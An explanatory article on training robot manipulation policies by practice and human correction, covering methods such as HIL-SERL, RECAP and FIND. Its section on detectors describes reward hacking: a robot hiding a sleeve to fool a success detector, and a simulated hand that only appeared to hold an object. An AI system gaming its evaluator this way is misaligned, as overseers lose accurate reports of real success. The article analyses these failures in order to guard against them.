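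During practice, the VLA proposes a chunk of movements. The small policy receives the token, the state of the robot's joints and this proposal, and outputs its own chunk of ten commands, which lasts a fifth of a second. Training adjusts the policy to reduce

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the token with the joint state, a is the policy's chunk, ã is the VLA's proposal, and β sets how strongly training pulls the policy towards that proposal. Suppose β is 1 and an edit has a squared distance of 0.04 from the proposal. If the edit raises the Q-value by 0.05, it is worth making. If it raises the Q-value by only 0.03, it is not. When the team removed this pull, performance fell more than when they removed any other component.

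A policy that sees the proposal and is penalized for departing from it may simply copy it. The engineers therefore replace the proposal with zeros in half of the training examples, a technique they call reference-action dropout, so that the policy has to learn to produce sensible movements without it. On the robot, the policy always receives the proposal.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a robot that learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster than human operators after two hours of training, including 15 minutes of robot data. Its median attempt took 66 steps (1.3 seconds at 50 steps a second), compared with 146 steps (2.9 seconds) for human operators and 228 (4.6 seconds) for the original VLA. Half of the new policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The VLA tended to approach the port, back off and try again,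 whereas the new policy pressed the connector in and wiggled it if it caught, a technique that did not appear in any demonstration.

The VLA was already reliable on this task, so almost all of the gain was in speed. Imitating the corrections gave a similar success rate but improved speed much less. Reliability improved more on harder stages, such as driving a tiny screw, where success rose from 20 to 65 percent. RLT still needs a person throughout training to decide when the small policy takes over from the VLA, label each attempt and correct the robot if necessary.

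*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design that adds a learned correction to the action of the frozen imitation policy. The correction starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly like that policy. When a person takes over, the difference between the person's action and the policy's action becomes a training target for the correction. If the policy would move the gripper 4 millimetres left and the person moves it 1 millimetre right, the target correction is 5 millimetres right. The robot also loses a little reward for the three steps before each of the first two takeovers in an attempt.

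The imitation policies, each trained on 20 demonstrations, succeeded 28 to 70 percent of the time on five tasks. After at most 45 minutes of practice, the corrected versions reached 88 to 100 percent. Without learning directly from the person's corrections, they reached only 20 percent on the easiest task. A person also makes practice safer. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), which adds corrections to frozen models including a VLA, an hour of unaided practice at inserting a plug caused 15 emergency stops, compared with two when a person could intervene.

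Robot hands with several fingers are harder to train, because random changes to individual joints mostly ruin a grasp. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WHIRL, which adds corrections to a frozen policy for an arm and a 16-joint hand. WHIRL reduces the hand's corrections to three coordinated patterns of finger movement. It also trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, to estimate the chance that the operator is about to take over. The policy learns to avoid actions for which that chance is high. Yin and colleagues keep this estimate out of the reward, because it reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger.

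WHIRL succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of attempts on five tasks, including picking up a Lego piece and putting an object in a drawer. The same approach without the world model succeeded in 60 to 83 percent. On one drawer task, the share of steps under human control at the end of training fell from 11.3 to 1.8 percent. Each result comes from one training run, with one operator who knew which method was running. The comparison method follows the main idea of HIL-SERL but is not HIL-SERL itself.

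### Why results differ between laboratories

HIL-SERL has not always repeated its perfect scores. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a different team at Tsinghua University, reports its lowest scores. The team's own method, also called ReF-HIL, relies more heavily on human data. It learns a separate value function, mainly from successful human attempts, and uses it as a floor so that the main Q-function does not undervalue what people did. It also learns a boundary around human actions. The policy can pursue higher Q-values within this boundary, but training pulls it back if it goes outside.

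ReF-HIL reached final success rates of 92 to 100 percent on five tasks. Starting from the same 20 demonstrations, HIL-SERL succeeded in 17 percent of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block, 7 percent at fitting a gear and 2 percent at unscrewing a cap. It never succeeded at inserting a plug or routing a cable. Results from other tests fall in between, including those in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched the original scores in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*.

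| Test | Tasks | HIL-SERL success rate | Training time or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | 12 skills | 100% on each | 1–2.5 hours; 6 for the timing belt |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 insertion, hanging and drawer tasks | 100% on each | 6–70 minutes, same start every time |
| Deng and colleagues | 5 tasks on one arm | 81% on average | 20 attempts per task |
| *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | 5 tasks | 58% on average, 10% on assembly | 140 minutes for assembly |
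| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 3 insertion and 2 cable tasks | 84–100% on insertion, 0% on cables | 20–45 minutes |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5 tasks | 0–17% | Varied starting positions |
| Xu and colleagues | Ethernet insertion | Failed to learn | 50 commands a second |

Part of the spread comes from how much the robot has to explore. Liu and colleagues started every attempt in the same position, and their software let the gripper move only a few centimetres sideways and turn about one degree. Xu and colleagues set no such limits, and they attribute HIL-SERL's failure to the lack of limits and the faster control. At ten commands a second, a ten-second attempt has 100 steps, and with a discount factor (γ) of 0.97, a success at the end is worth about 0.05 at the start. At 50 commands a second, the same attempt has 500 steps, and the success is worth less than a millionth unless engineers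 change γ. RLT reduces the number of steps by scoring ten commands at a time.

Faster control cannot explain the Tsinghua results, because that robot also ran at ten commands a second. Training time may explain some of the other results. Iavorskaia and colleagues stopped training on the cable tasks after 45 minutes, whereas the timing belt task had needed six hours. The zero scores they reported show that HIL-SERL learns such tasks slowly, but it might have succeeded with more training.

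Laboratories also differ in what they count as a success. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work counted training attempts as successes even if a person had helped, while they count only those the robot finishes alone. In one test by Iavorskaia and colleagues, the robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge first. HIL-SERL got the lid in every time, but in 16 percent of attempts it pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. The team counted these attempts as failures, which lowered the score from 100 to 84 percent.

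Even the ranking of methods can change from one test to another. SiLRI did better than HG-DAgger when SiLRI's developers had robots push a T-shaped block, but in the Tsinghua test of a similar task, HG-DAgger scored 87 percent and SiLRI 55 percent. ResFiT, which learns corrections without human help, never exceeded 4 percent in the tests by Iavorskaia and colleagues, although plain imitation of the same number of demonstrations reached at least 60 percent. With the robot hand used for WHIRL, ResFiT succeeded 63 to 83 percent of the time.

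These reversals suggest that the operator, the hardware and the tuning matter about as much as the algorithm. Each team also knows its own method best, and of the later tests in the table, only RLT's involved any of HIL-SERL's developers (two of them). The number of training runs matters too. Iavorskaia and colleagues trained each policy three times, and the results differed by at most 4 percentage points. The error margins in the Tsinghua study come from repeated tests of finished policies, so they do not measure how much scores vary between training runs. Near-perfect performance on a narrow skill within hours is well established, since several methods have achieved it in different laboratories, but a company that installs HIL-SERL at a new workstation should still expect to spend time tuning it.

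### When to use this kind of training

This training works best on a short, precise stage that is easy to reset and has a clear outcome. If the stage is short, a single reward at the end still helps the robot learn the early actions. Easy resets matter because RLT needs between 400 and 1,000 attempts per task. On the Ethernet task, resets and other overhead took up 105 of the 120 minutes. The reward has to cover everything that matters, as the lid example shows, because a policy will use any shortcut the reward allows.

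Failures also have to do little damage. An Ethernet plug can catch on its housing hundreds of times without much harm, but nobody would let a robot practise that way with wine glasses. This is an important limit on the feedback argument. Engineers may be able to fix a known problem in an afternoon, but only after someone has identified the stage that fails and found a safe way to repeat it.

Training a skill this way saves time overall only if the robot repeats the task often enough. RLT saves about 3.2 seconds per Ethernet insertion compared with the original VLA, so the robot needs roughly 2,200 insertions to make up for the two hours of training. A factory might reach that number in a few days, but a household robot never would.

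If a model already handles most of the task, it makes sense to freeze it and train only the difficult stage. The resulting robot is usually somewhat slower. On three insertion tasks, successful attempts took 2.0 to 2.7 seconds with HIL-SERL and 2.7 to 6.0 seconds with Res-HIL. A weak starting policy can also make learning harder. When Luo, Xu and colleagues tested learned corrections without human guidance, the robot never completed the memory or dashboard tasks, for which the underlying imitation policy was poor. Res-HIL succeeded from a starting success rate of 28 percent, but it had a person showing it what to correct.

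### Overfitting to one station

A policy trained at one workstation can come to depend on details of that workstation. In one version of a task by Iavorskaia and colleagues, a robot had to route a cable around a cylinder that its two cameras could not see during the routing. Res-HIL still succeeded 88 percent of the time. The team varied the robot's grip on the cable and its starting position, but apparently not the position of the cylinder, so the policy could learn where the cylinder always stood. If someone moved the cylinder, the robot would be unable to see the change.

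HIL-SERL has some protection against this. The policy measures the gripper's position relative to where it started, and the starting position varies, so a shifted motherboard resembles situations from training. In demonstrations, the robot inserted a memory module even while someone moved the board. But the variation in training was small, up to 4 centimetres and 6 degrees for the memory module, and 2 centimetres and 1 degree for a solid-state drive. Training did not include new rooms or differently mounted cameras.

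Even at the same station, a policy can overfit to the positions from which its attempts start. Xu and colleagues first trained the screw and zip-tie policies from prepared positions, with the robot already holding the parts. They then continued training on the full task, because the VLA's earlier movements left the parts in more varied positions. Success on the full task was still lower than from prepared positions, partly because the robot also made mistakes in the earlier stages.

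A training curve does not reveal this kind of overfitting if the tests use the same station and range of starting positions. Yin and colleagues tested WHIRL only within the region where they had trained it. Engineers can look for overfitting by changing one condition at a time. Suppose a policy seats 98 of 100 memory modules at its own station, 95 with a different lamp, and 55 on a second robot whose wrist camera is slightly misaligned. The camera is then the main problem, and further training should include several camera positions.

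Luo, Xu and colleagues expect that longer training with more variation would make their policies more robust. A company could instead train a separate policy at each station. At two hours each, 50 stations would take 100 hours of an operator's time and leave the company with 50 policies to maintain.

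## Improving a general-purpose robot model from its own attempts

Fifty separate policies are hard to maintain, and a small policy that edits a frozen VLA doesn't improve the VLA itself. Engineers can instead retrain the whole general-purpose model on the robot's own attempts. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published a reinforcement learning (RL) method for this called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The company used it to train π*0.6, a VLA with about 5 billion parameters.

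RECAP trains the model on every attempt, including the failures. It uses a value function to estimate whether each stretch of movement went better or worse than expected, and tags the stretch accordingly. The model learns which movements go with each tag. When the robot is working, the model always receives the "better" tag, so it produces movements of that kind.

### Scoring an attempt

People rate each attempt on several measures of quality, and the company combines the ratings into one label, success or failure. RECAP turns this label into rewards. The reward is −1 for every step before the last. For the last step, it is 0 if the attempt succeeded and −C if it failed, where C is a large constant. RECAP doesn't discount later rewards, so a robot that will succeed 400 steps from now has a return of −400. C has to be large so that failing early doesn't give a higher return than succeeding.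 If C were 100, dropping the shirt at once would give a return of −100, while folding it properly would give −400.

The software then divides each value by the maximum length of an attempt at that task, so that all values fall between −1 and 0 and one value function can cover both short and long tasks.

This value function is a smaller model that receives the same images and instructions as the policy. It doesn't output a single number. It divides the scale from −1 to 0 into 201 bins and gives each bin a probability, and training moves the probability towards the bin that matches how the attempt actually turned out. The value V is the average over the bins:

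V = Σ p(b) · v(b)

where p(b) is the probability of bin b and v(b) is the value it stands for.

Suppose attempts can last 1,000 steps, a success counts as −0.001 for each step it still takes, and a failure counts as −1. When a sleeve is trapped, the robot succeeds half of the time after 200 more steps and fails otherwise, so the value is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6. A shirt that the robot is certain to fold after 600 more steps also has a value of −0.6. Treating these two situations as equally good may be acceptable for laundry, but engineers who wanted a robot to be careful with wine glasses would have to make failure count for more.

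Physical Intelligence trains the value function only on final outcomes, so errors cannot spread backwards through an attempt as they can in Wang and colleagues' system. The company calls this approach simple and highly reliable but less optimal than an off-policy Q-function. One drawback is that the values reflect all the people and older policies that contributed data, not just the current policy.

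### Tagging each action

To calculate the advantage of an action, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second of movement:

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

If a task allows at most 1,000 steps and the value function predicts 400 more, V(now) is −0.4. The next 50 steps add a reward of −50/1,000 = −0.05. If the value function then predicts 300 more steps, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.3 + 0.4 = +0.05, because the robot used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer to the end. If it predicts 350, the advantage is 0 because the robot progressed exactly as predicted. If it predicts 420, perhaps because a sleeve slipped, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.42 + 0.4 = −0.07.

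Real tasks are longer, so the signal is weaker. At 50 steps a second, a 200-second attempt has 10,000 steps, and one second corresponds to only 0.005 on the scale. An error of 0.01 in either value estimate is twice that size. Such errors may help explain why Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of only 49.6 percent in *STEAM* when they reran RECAP on four of their own tasks.

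The company sets a threshold for each task so that about 40 percent of the data from the robot's own attempts gets the tag "positive". A stretch with a positive advantage may therefore not get the tag. For T-shirts and shorts, the company chose about 10 percent, because the starting policy was already reliable but slow, and only its fastest stretches were worth copying. Because the tags are relative, even a poor policy gets positive tags on its better moments, which gives it better behavior to learn from.

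The tag is ordinary text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", which the model receives along with its instruction. The model then learns to predict the recorded action, as in imitation learning. Suppose that when a sleeve is trapped, the robot pulls it free in 40 percent of the recorded cases and folds at once in the other 60 percent, and that 90 percent of the pulls and 10 percent of the immediate folds have positive tags. Then 36 percent of all cases are positive pulls and 6 percent are positive folds. A model that has learned this pattern and receives the positive tag will pull the sleeve free 0.36/0.42 = 86 percent of the time.

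Engineers can strengthen this effect without more training. The general rule for the new policy is

π_new(a) ∝ π(a) · [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β

where π(a) is the probability of action a without a tag, π(a | positive) is its probability with the positive tag, and β sets the strength. With β at 1, this is simply the tagged policy. With β at 2, the robot in the example pulls the sleeve free 98 percent of the time. The model has to know both probabilities, so training leaves out the tag 30 percent of the time. High settings of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive. Physical Intelligence therefore relied mainly on the threshold and used moderate settings, such as 1.5 to 2.5, only where they helped.

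RECAP tags all human corrections as positive instead of using the value function to judge them. If an operator fumbles after taking over, the model learns the fumble as good behaviour. *ROVE* was designed to prevent this.

### Repeating the cycle

For each new task, the company starts with a version of π*0.6 it pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. It fine-tunes this version on demonstrations of the new task, all tagged positive. The robots then practise the task, sometimes with an operator who can take over. The company adds these attempts to the earlier data, retrains the value function, recalculates the tags and retrains the policy. The robots then practise again with the new policy.

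Each round of training starts from the original pre-trained checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), not from the previous round's policy. Physical Intelligence found that this helps to avoid drift, the buildup of small unwanted changes from one version to the next. Improvements still carry over because the data from earlier rounds stay in the training set. Restarting should also make mistakes easier to undo, because engineers can remove a batch with wrong labels and train again, whereas a policy built on its predecessor would already have learned from those labels.

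### What practice achieved

The company tested RECAP on two-armed robots with three cameras. People had already demonstrated every task, so the results below show what practice added.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 attempts in each of two rounds, no corrections | Throughput up by 50 percent |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 autonomous attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
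| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 autonomous attempts, 429 with corrections, one round | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | 600 seconds | 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |
| T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 600 attempts in each of two rounds | 97 percent success |

Final success rates were near or above 90 percent on every task except varied laundry. Much of the gain was in speed. If failures fall from 20 to 10 percent, a robot completes only 12.5 percent more tasks in the same number of attempts, so most of a doubling in throughput would have to come from working faster. The reward of −1 for every step favors finishing quickly, an incentive that plain imitation lacks.

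On T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised the success rate above 90 percent and the second mainly made the robot faster. The company used no corrections because the robot was approaching the speed of its human operators, who found it hard to improve on its performance. Corrections may therefore become less useful as a policy gets better, though the robot can keep practicing.

Box assembly improved less smoothly. After the first round, the success rate rose but throughput fell, so the robot must have been working more slowly. A factory that installed this update would have produced fewer boxes an hour, which is one reason to test every version before release. After the second round, throughput was twice its starting level, and most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

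Physical Intelligence also filmed long runs outside these tests. The robots folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory without interruption. These demonstrations show that the policies can run for hours in real workplaces, but they do not provide a failure rate.

The collar experiment is the most direct test of whether practice can remove a known mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. Every attempt began with the shirt flat on the table, in a position where the earlier policy often got the collar wrong. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

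According to the paper's main text, the robot learned this without corrections, but an appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The company may have recorded the corrections without training on them, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The result is still strong evidence that RECAP can remove a specific mistake, but it is weaker evidence that practice alone was enough.

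The conditions were also unusually favourable. The engineers had already identified the mistake, knew a starting position that often caused it, and could easily repeat it hundreds of times. They tested the new policy on the same shirt in the same position, so a laundry owner can't tell from the 97 percent result whether the policy would get the collar of a stiff white shirt right.

### Why two other methods did worse

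On the T-shirts and shorts task, Physical Intelligence compared RECAP with two established ways of using advantages. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP, and neither improved much on the policy the robots had before practice.

Advantage-weighted regression, or AWR, imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. The weight of an action is

exp(A/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the method favours high advantages. With τ at 0.05, an action with an advantage of +0.05 has a weight of 2.7, and one with −0.07 has a weight of 0.25. The good action counts 11 times as much, and the model learns very little from the bad one. Physical Intelligence describes this as a kind of filtered imitation, which wastes much of the data. RECAP uses the bad action at full weight, as an example of what a negative tag means. In the test, AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy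 was much slower.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, makes actions with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how far each update can move the policy. It requires the probability of each recorded action under the policy. This is hard to compute for π*0.6, which produces movements by flow matching, turning random numbers into an action chunk over several steps, so the team had to approximate it. PPO is also an on-policy method, and the real robots could not supply fresh attempts after every few updates. To keep training stable on older data, the team had to limit each update very tightly, and the policy improved little.

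The comparison is limited to one task, and AWR and PPO both started from π0.6, which lacked the reinforcement learning that π*0.6 received in pre-training. Some of RECAP's lead may come from that difference. But AWR and PPO trained on data that RECAP's better policies had collected, which should have helped them.

Researchers still use weighting. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) uses it to update a VLA while a single robot works. Tagging did well in one company's test with a large model and old data, but that result does not rule out the alternatives.

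### What still depends on people

RECAP reduces the need for demonstrations, but people still label the attempts, take over when necessary and reset the scene. For the box task, people had to judge 1,920 attempts over two rounds. Physical Intelligence suggests that a VLA could eventually plan its own resets.

The company also calls its approach to exploration largely greedy. The robot does what currently seems best, and anything new comes from randomness in the policy or from a person taking over. This works if the policy already does the right thing occasionally, so practice is more likely to fix an unreliable skill than to add a missing one. If a robot pulls a trapped sleeve free in one attempt out of 20, RECAP can tag those attempts positive and make the behavior more common. If the robot never frees the sleeve, RECAP has no successful attempts to tag, and a person has to show it how.

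RECAP also trains in batches, so a robot repeats a newly discovered mistake until the next round of training. The company chose batches for convenience and expects continuous updates to be possible.

### Returning the experience to one model

RECAP produces a specialist for each task, so the company again has several policies to maintain. In April 2026, the company introduced π0.7, a general model that learns from the specialists' experience. The model trains on demonstrations, videos of people, attempts from RECAP training and other attempts the company recorded while testing earlier models (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*).

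π0.7 extends the idea of the tag. Instead of "positive" or "negative", its training data include the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a mark on segments that contain a mistake. People supply the scores and the marks, so the model does not depend on a value function. On the job, engineers ask for a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a duration that only the fastest 15 percent of recorded attempts achieved.

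A single π0.7 model matched the specialists on all the tasks from the RECAP tests and had higher throughput on varied laundry and boxes. A version trained without the autonomous attempts did worse on every one of these tasks, especially in throughput. A version trained with the attempts but without labels of their quality also did worse. The model therefore benefits from the robots' own attempts, but it needs labels showing which ones were good. It also depends on the specialists, because many of the good attempts would not exist without RECAP training.

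It is less clear whether practice helps with tasks that the robots have not practised. π0.7 succeeded 80 percent of the time at folding shirts on a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data. Ten expert operators succeeded 80.6 percent of the time on their first try at this task with the same arms. Some of π0.7's skill could come from the specialist models' laundry practice on smaller robots. But the comparison with a version trained without autonomous attempts covered only practised tasks, so it can't separate the effect of practice from that of the demonstrations here.

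Another test suggests that variety matters more for new tasks. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20 percent of the robot data with the most varied tasks, success on unfamiliar short tasks dropped substantially, much more than when they removed a random 20 percent. Folding the same kinds of garment thousands of times adds little variety, so by itself it may not help much with unfamiliar tasks.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model often has success rates above 90 percent on familiar tasks, compared with 60 to 80 percent on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. This comparison is uncertain because the company cannot be sure what the model's training data contains. Its blog post *π0.7* (2026) gives the example of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company had not collected data for this task, but after a long search it found two recordings of a robot closing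 an air fryer.

A person can also correct a robot by talking to it, which takes less work than steering its arms. In the air fryer test, π0.7 completed part of the task from a general instruction, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, for example by telling it to open the air fryer. The company then used these spoken steps to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could do the task without coaching. This works when the robot can already make each movement but doesn't know the order, so it wouldn't help a robot whose grip keeps slipping.

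### Gains on objects the robot never practised with

*KinetIQ Ascend*, which the robot maker Humanoid published on June 25, 2026, addresses transfer more directly. It is a company's account of its own product, but it includes several useful comparisons. The robots practised each task around the clock for three to five days with PPO. Humanoid made PPO workable by adding random noise to one of the steps that generate an action, which lets the software calculate the action's probability. The robots also sent fresh attempts to the training computers, which fits the idea that old data caused much of PPO's trouble in the RECAP test.

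In one task, a robot picked an item out of a cluttered box and handed it to a person. It practised only with water bottles. Success with bottles rose from 80 to 98 percent, and throughput rose by 85 percent. Humanoid then tested the robot on objects it had not practised with. Throughput rose by 40 percent for snack cans, which are similar in shape to bottles, and by 13 percent for small soft bags.

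Humanoid concludes that practice with one object improves the general skill of picking. However, the robot had already learned from demonstrations with all of these objects, so the test shows only that practice improved familiar skills and doesn't show that the robot can handle new objects. The gain also shrank as the objects became less like bottles. According to Humanoid, the robot was already good with bags, which also require a grasp it couldn't practise on bottles. A company could therefore save time by having its robot practise with a few typical objects, but practice with bottles probably won't fix a mistake that happens only with bags.

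In another task, the robot moved steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor. It practised only the picking stage, but throughput for the whole task rose from 291 to 412 rings an hour. This was partly because Humanoid raised the speed of the robot's commands to 1.5 times the original in two steps, letting it practise after each step until its grasps were reliable again. The average cycle fell from 27.2 to 19.5 seconds. The speed-up alone would have cut it to 18.1 seconds if nothing had gone wrong, so the unpractised stage may not have become more skilful, but it kept working at the higher speed. Similarly, the handover robot could still use whichever arm it was told to, although it had not practised this.

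These figures are more credible because Humanoid kept testing the original policy during training, in about 10 percent of attempts. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the original policy's reward rose just as much, so conditions had become easier and the training had achieved nothing. If Humanoid had compared the new results with the previous week's, the training would have appeared to work.

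The company's prediction that more practice will bring success to 99.9 percent is less certain. It is based on a real training run whose early part resembled a simulated run that later reached 100 percent. A robot that hands over 2,000 items a day fails 40 times a day at 98 percent success and would fail twice at 99.9 percent. The last failures may well involve rare situations missing from the simulation.

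Practice can also damage behaviour that the reward doesn't cover. Humanoid's policy plans each chunk of movement while the robot is still finishing the previous one, so the new chunk has to begin by copying the end of the old one. The reward covered only the movements the robot carried out, and nothing kept the copy accurate. Small copying errors fed into the next chunk and grew. During long runs, the arm that was not doing the task drifted out of position, and eventually training broke down. Humanoid fixed this by adding a penalty for inaccurate copying. Engineers who watched only the success rate could have missed the drift early on, because success depended on the other arm.

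## Practising without a person present

In most of the systems described so far, a person has to stay beside the robot while it practises. That person corrects mistakes, chooses what the robot should practise, judges whether each attempt succeeded, and resets the scene. Developers have automated the last three of these jobs for some tabletop tasks. Judging matters most, because a robot that practises alone will learn to do whatever is labelled a success.

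### Judging success

An image classifier like HIL-SERL's works well for a fixed task, but engineers have to collect new examples for every other task.

Engineers can also train a model to estimate how many steps remain, much as RECAP's value function does, and use the estimate as a reward. Demonstrations supply the training data at no extra cost, since a recording of a completed task shows how many steps were left at every moment. The reward for each step is the drop in the estimate:

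r = d(s) − d(s′)

where d(s) is the estimated number of steps left now and d(s′) is the estimate after the next movement. If the estimate falls from 400 to 390, the reward is 10. If a sleeve then slips and the estimate rises to 430, the reward is −40. The attempt counts as a success once the estimate falls below a small threshold. With γ at 1, a robot can't collect rewards by folding and unfolding the same sleeve, because the gains and losses cancel out. But the estimates are least reliable in situations that no demonstration contains, and a failing robot often ends up in one.

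General-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can judge whether a robot has succeeded at a new task without extra training. FIND, a system from the Technical University of Darmstadt and other institutions, takes a picture before and after each attempt and asks such a model whether the robot did what it was told. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, tested five models on 100 pairs of pictures from FIND's own tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra matched the human labels on all 100 pairs, and the other four models matched them on 95 to 98.

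A broader test was much less encouraging. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognises. Guessing scores 0.5.

Newer models would probably do better, but the kind of task also explains part of the difference. Detectors did well when the outcome was visible in which object had moved, but little better than guessing when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks full of such details. FIND's tasks, such as putting a cube in a bowl or opening a drawer, are the easier kind to judge. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.7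 Flash, to help judge a harder task, putting an earbud into its charging case. The model could not distinguish a properly seated earbud from one resting on top, so a person had to check the labels.

Navasardyan and colleagues found no easy remedy. Detectors built specifically to spot robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. A majority vote of the best three models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the top score by about two points, correcting 223 wrong verdicts but spoiling 160 correct ones. The models also tended to report success when the evidence was unclear, which harms training more than mistakenly reporting failure because it rewards failed attempts.

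### When training exploits the detector

Suppose a robot tries to fold 1,000 shirts and succeeds with 900. The detector passes every success but also 10 percent of the failures, so it rewards 10 failed attempts. These make up 1.1 percent of the 910 rewarded attempts.

If the errors are random, they do little harm. A way of folding that succeeds with probability p earns an average reward of

p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.9p

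This still rises with p, so better ways of folding still earn more.

Now suppose that in all 10 bad attempts, the robot tucked a crumpled sleeve under the shirt, where the camera couldn't see it, and that the detector passes this every time. In the other 990 attempts, the robot folded the shirt properly and succeeded 900 times. Folding properly therefore earns an average reward of 0.909, while hiding the sleeve earns 1. The average over all attempts is 0.91, so hiding the sleeve has an advantage of +0.09 and folding properly has an advantage of about −0.001. Training will therefore make the robot hide the sleeve more often.

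The odds that the robot hides the sleeve start at 1 to 99. If each round of training triples them, the robot hides the sleeve in 71 percent of attempts after five rounds. The success rate measured by the detector rises from 91 to 97 percent, while the real rate falls from 90 to 26 percent. The unchanged detector now counts 96 percent of failures as successes, up from 10 percent. A detector's accuracy in advance tests is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy at the end of training, because training changes which kinds of failure the robot produces.

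A bad habit could also spread between robots that learn from one another's successes. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) covers a method in which 96 real robots learn this way.

OpenAI described a well-known case in 2017, when its researchers trained a simulated robot hand on people's judgments of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judging the clips were the detector, and the camera angle fooled them. Clear cases on real robots are harder to find. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through its opening, which is probably a mild case, since the lid did go in.

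Engineers can make a detector harder to fool by giving it more than one kind of evidence. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, the zip-tie check requires two cameras to show the strap passing through the head. The pin-insertion check combines the camera image with the arm's height and the force on it. The earbud check waits until the gripper has opened, and it can require a result to hold across several images.

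People can also judge a sample of attempts separately. At the end of training with FIND, the detector classed 70.4 percent of attempts as successful, and people classed 71.9 percent as successful in tests. Because these were different attempts, the detector's judgments could still differ slightly from people's, but the figures rule out anything like the sleeve example.

### Resetting the scene

Fang and colleagues describe several earlier ways to reset a scene without a person. *Leave No Trace* (2017) trained one policy to do a task and another to return everything to its starting state. In 2021, Gupta and colleagues grouped tasks so that the end of one could be the start of another. MEDAL++ (2023) learned both to do a task and to undo it. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a second robot acted as a teacher for a humanoid, resetting it and keeping it safe.

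A robot can often undo a successful attempt easily, but a failed one may leave the scene hard to restore. Fang and colleagues argue that putting scattered objects back can be harder than the task itself, and that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it was meant to learn. FIND therefore leaves the scene as it is and looks for another task that the robot can practise from there. For example, after the robot has put a cube in a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out.

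The team tested this with one arm and eight tasks in four reversible pairs: putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, stacking two cubes and unstacking them, opening a drawer and closing it, and hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. A vision-language model checks the table against a fixed list of tasks and selects the ones that are possible. GPT-5.6 Terra selected correctly in 96 of 100 scenes.

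In a six-hour run that the team considers representative, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The robot had dropped an object in an awkward position in 21 of these cases, could not easily separate the objects in seven, and could not reach an object in two. One person could probably look after several such robots, but the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so a robot left alone overnight would probably get stuck within the first hour. Most of the visits followed failures that left objects in positions the VLA's training data barely covered, and practice after deployment is supposed to address such unfamiliar situations.

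Robots also can't undo many useful tasks. For example, a robot can take a mug off its stand again, but it can't put spilled coffee back in the mug.

### Choosing what to practise

Once FIND knows which tasks are possible, it favours those the robot is worst at. Each task gets a weight

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum. If three tasks are possible and their success rates are 90, 60 and 50 percent, their weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the robot picks them 10, 40 and 50 percent of the time. The minimum keeps the robot returning now and then to tasks it has mastered, which reveals whether later training has damaged them.

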